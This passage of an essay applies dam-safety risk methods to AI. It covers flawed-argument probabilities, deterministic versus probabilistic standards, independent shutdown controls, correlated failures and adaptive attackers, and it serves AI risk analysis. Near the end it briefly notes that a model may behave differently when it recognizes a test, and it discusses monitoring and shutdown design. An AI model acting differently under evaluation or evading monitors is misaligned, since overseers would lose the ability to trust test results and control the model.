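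A stated probability for a new model's capability would therefore measure the forecaster's confidence, not a frequency. It could still be useful if the forecaster had a track record. The committee's test for climate models suggests that forecasters could build one by applying their method to information from two years ago and checking whether it gives a reasonable probability to what later AI models did. A few dozen forecasts could show whether a forecaster's 90 percent ranges are reliable, but not whether an estimate of "1 in a million" is.

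### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities have another weakness, which applies to dams as well as AI. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a scientific argument may itself contain a mistake. Their main example was the claim that a new particle collider could not destroy the earth. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the event it is supposed to rule out, then:

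P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability that the argument gives. P(X|not A) is how likely the event would be if the argument were worthless. Suppose that an argument gives a probability of 1 in 1 million, that there is a 1 percent chance it is unsound, and that the event would then have a 10 percent chance:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = about 0.001

The true risk is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Changing the inputs shows which improvements would help:

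| Change to the example | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| More precise calculation | 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Better checking | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second, independent argument | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% for both | 10% | about 1 in 90,000 |
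| Better protection if the argument fails | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.1% | about 1 in 90,000 |

A more precise calculation does not help here, but a second argument helps a great deal, provided that its errors are independent of those in the first.

The formula is more useful for finding the number that matters most than for calculating an exact risk. It shows that a claim of 1 in 1 million requires an argument with almost no chance of error. But nobody knows the chance that an argument is unsound, so the formula replaces one doubtful number with three. Used carelessly, it could also make any harmless activity look dangerous, because no argument is certain.

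Dam engineers have an advantage with the last input, the risk if the argument fails. Even if a PMP estimate is worthless, the records usually rule out a yearly chance as high as 10 percent of a storm exceeding it, because a century without such a storm would be almost impossible at that rate. In the table's last row, this risk is 1 in 1,000, which is realistic for a dam whose region has long records. A new AI model has no such record. If a developer's inability argument is wrong, the model might have had the dangerous ability since its release, and how much harm follows depends on its safeguards and on who uses it.

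### Mixing fixed requirements with probabilities

Other industries use both kinds of standard. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks, and they recommend the same for AI.

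They also argue that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. A model's ability to write malicious code causes harm only if somebody wants to use it, reaches a vulnerable target and gets past the defenses, and each step has its own probability. They propose one arrangement in which developers would model these chains of events, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. This resembles risk-informed dam safety, where the rainfall estimate is also only the start of the calculation.

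Touzet and colleagues see the deterministic half as the difficult one. Engineers design an aircraft part by part, but training produces an AI model whose inner workings even its developers understand poorly. They therefore call for research into AI systems that people can prove are safe. That would be valuable, but some fixed requirements don't depend on understanding the model. A company can limit the consequences of a model's abilities, though not the abilities themselves, by requiring that the model have no connection to a power station's controls, or that two people approve every order for dangerous DNA.

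### Practices that need no maximum

Dam engineers have several protections of this kind, and they reduce the harm when an estimate turns out to be too low.

**Classes based on consequences.** Dam regulators classify dams by the harm a failure would cause. AI regulators could classify systems the same way, considering what the systems control, how many people depend on them and whether anyone could withdraw them. The method transfers only partly, because an engineer can count the houses below a dam, but the damage an AI system could do also depends on its capabilities, which are uncertain.

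Engineers design a dam for two levels of earthquake. It has to keep working after a moderate one, but in the strongest one it only has to hold back its water. An AI company could likewise require its service to keep working through the misuse it sees every week, and plan separately for an attack in which the model proves far more capable than the tests suggested. The plan for the severe case should prevent any deaths, even though the company might have to shut the service down and lose a lot of money.

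**Controls that work after the damage.** Wieland warns that an earthquake may cause a landslide that blocks the outlets operators need to lower the reservoir afterward. A landslide can also send a wave over the dam, as happened at Vajont in Italy in 1963, when the dam stood but about 2,000 people died. Monitoring an AI model with a copy of itself would be an equivalent mistake, because whatever made the model fail might make the copy fail too. A shutdown system needs its own power supply, its own access controls and people who have practiced using it.

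Wieland suggests reassessing a dam's earthquake safety every 20 to 40 years, and sooner if the hazard, the safety rules or the dam's risk class changes. For AI, reassessing when something changes is more useful than following a fixed schedule. A developer could reassess a model whenever someone publishes a better method of eliciting its capabilities, gives it a new tool or releases it to a new group of users.

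**Emergency plans.** In the early 1970s, some engineers hoped to predict earthquakes and lower reservoirs beforehand, which Wieland calls a pipe dream. Early warning systems built about 20 years ago gave less than ten seconds' notice, too little to lower a reservoir. A flood alarm can still save lives, because water moves more slowly than earthquake waves. A flood traveling at 5 meters a second takes more than half an hour to reach a town 10 kilometers away. AI developers may similarly find it easier to detect harm as it begins than to predict which model will be able to cause it. Detection leaves time to respond to a plot that needs weeks in a laboratory, but probably not to an attack that spreads through computer networks in minutes.

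### Where AI differs from a dam

A dam stays much the same for decades, while developers release new AI models every few months. A review that takes a year would be useless for a model replaced after six months. But developers can delay a release until the review is finished, which engineers can't do with a storm. Regulators could require a review before release and have it expire when the model, its tools or its users change.

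The same model also runs in many places at once. Suppose 16,000 organizations each use a different system, and each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious failure. On average, 1.6 fail each year, and the others can learn from it. If they all use one model with the same chance of failure, the average is still 1.6 a year, but all 16,000 fail together about once in 10,000 years. Dams can also fail together, and more than 50 burst in South Carolina during a single storm in 2015, according to Leslie, but a storm only affects dams in a limited area.

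Risk-informed methods can deal with this if regulators count harm to all users as the consequence of one failure. Suppose each of the 16,000 failures would kill one person. Under the earlier limit of one death per 1,000 years, the model's chance of failing could be no higher than 1 in 16 million a year. No developer could show that by testing, so developers would have to limit the consequences, for example by releasing the model to 1 percent of their customers first. A developer that hosts the model can also correct every copy at once, which no dam owner can do. Neither measure works once people have downloaded the model.

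The hardest difference to deal with is that people and models adapt. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, whereas where a storm hits doesn't depend on which dam is weakest. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to attack a system, of which 999 have a 1 in 1 million chance of success and one has a 1 in 100 chance. An attack chosen at random succeeds about once in 90,000 tries, but an attacker who finds the weak point succeeds once in 100. A frequency based on past attacks will therefore be too low once attackers learn. A deterministic scenario is better here, because the developer can assume that the attacker has found the weakest point and ask what would still prevent serious harm.

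A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. More ordinary testing can't fully correct for this, because it would give the same misleading result. The developer can instead rely on restrictions that hold however the model behaves, such as keeping it off the internet or denying it the passwords it would need. But these restrictions often prevent the model from doing the work customers want.
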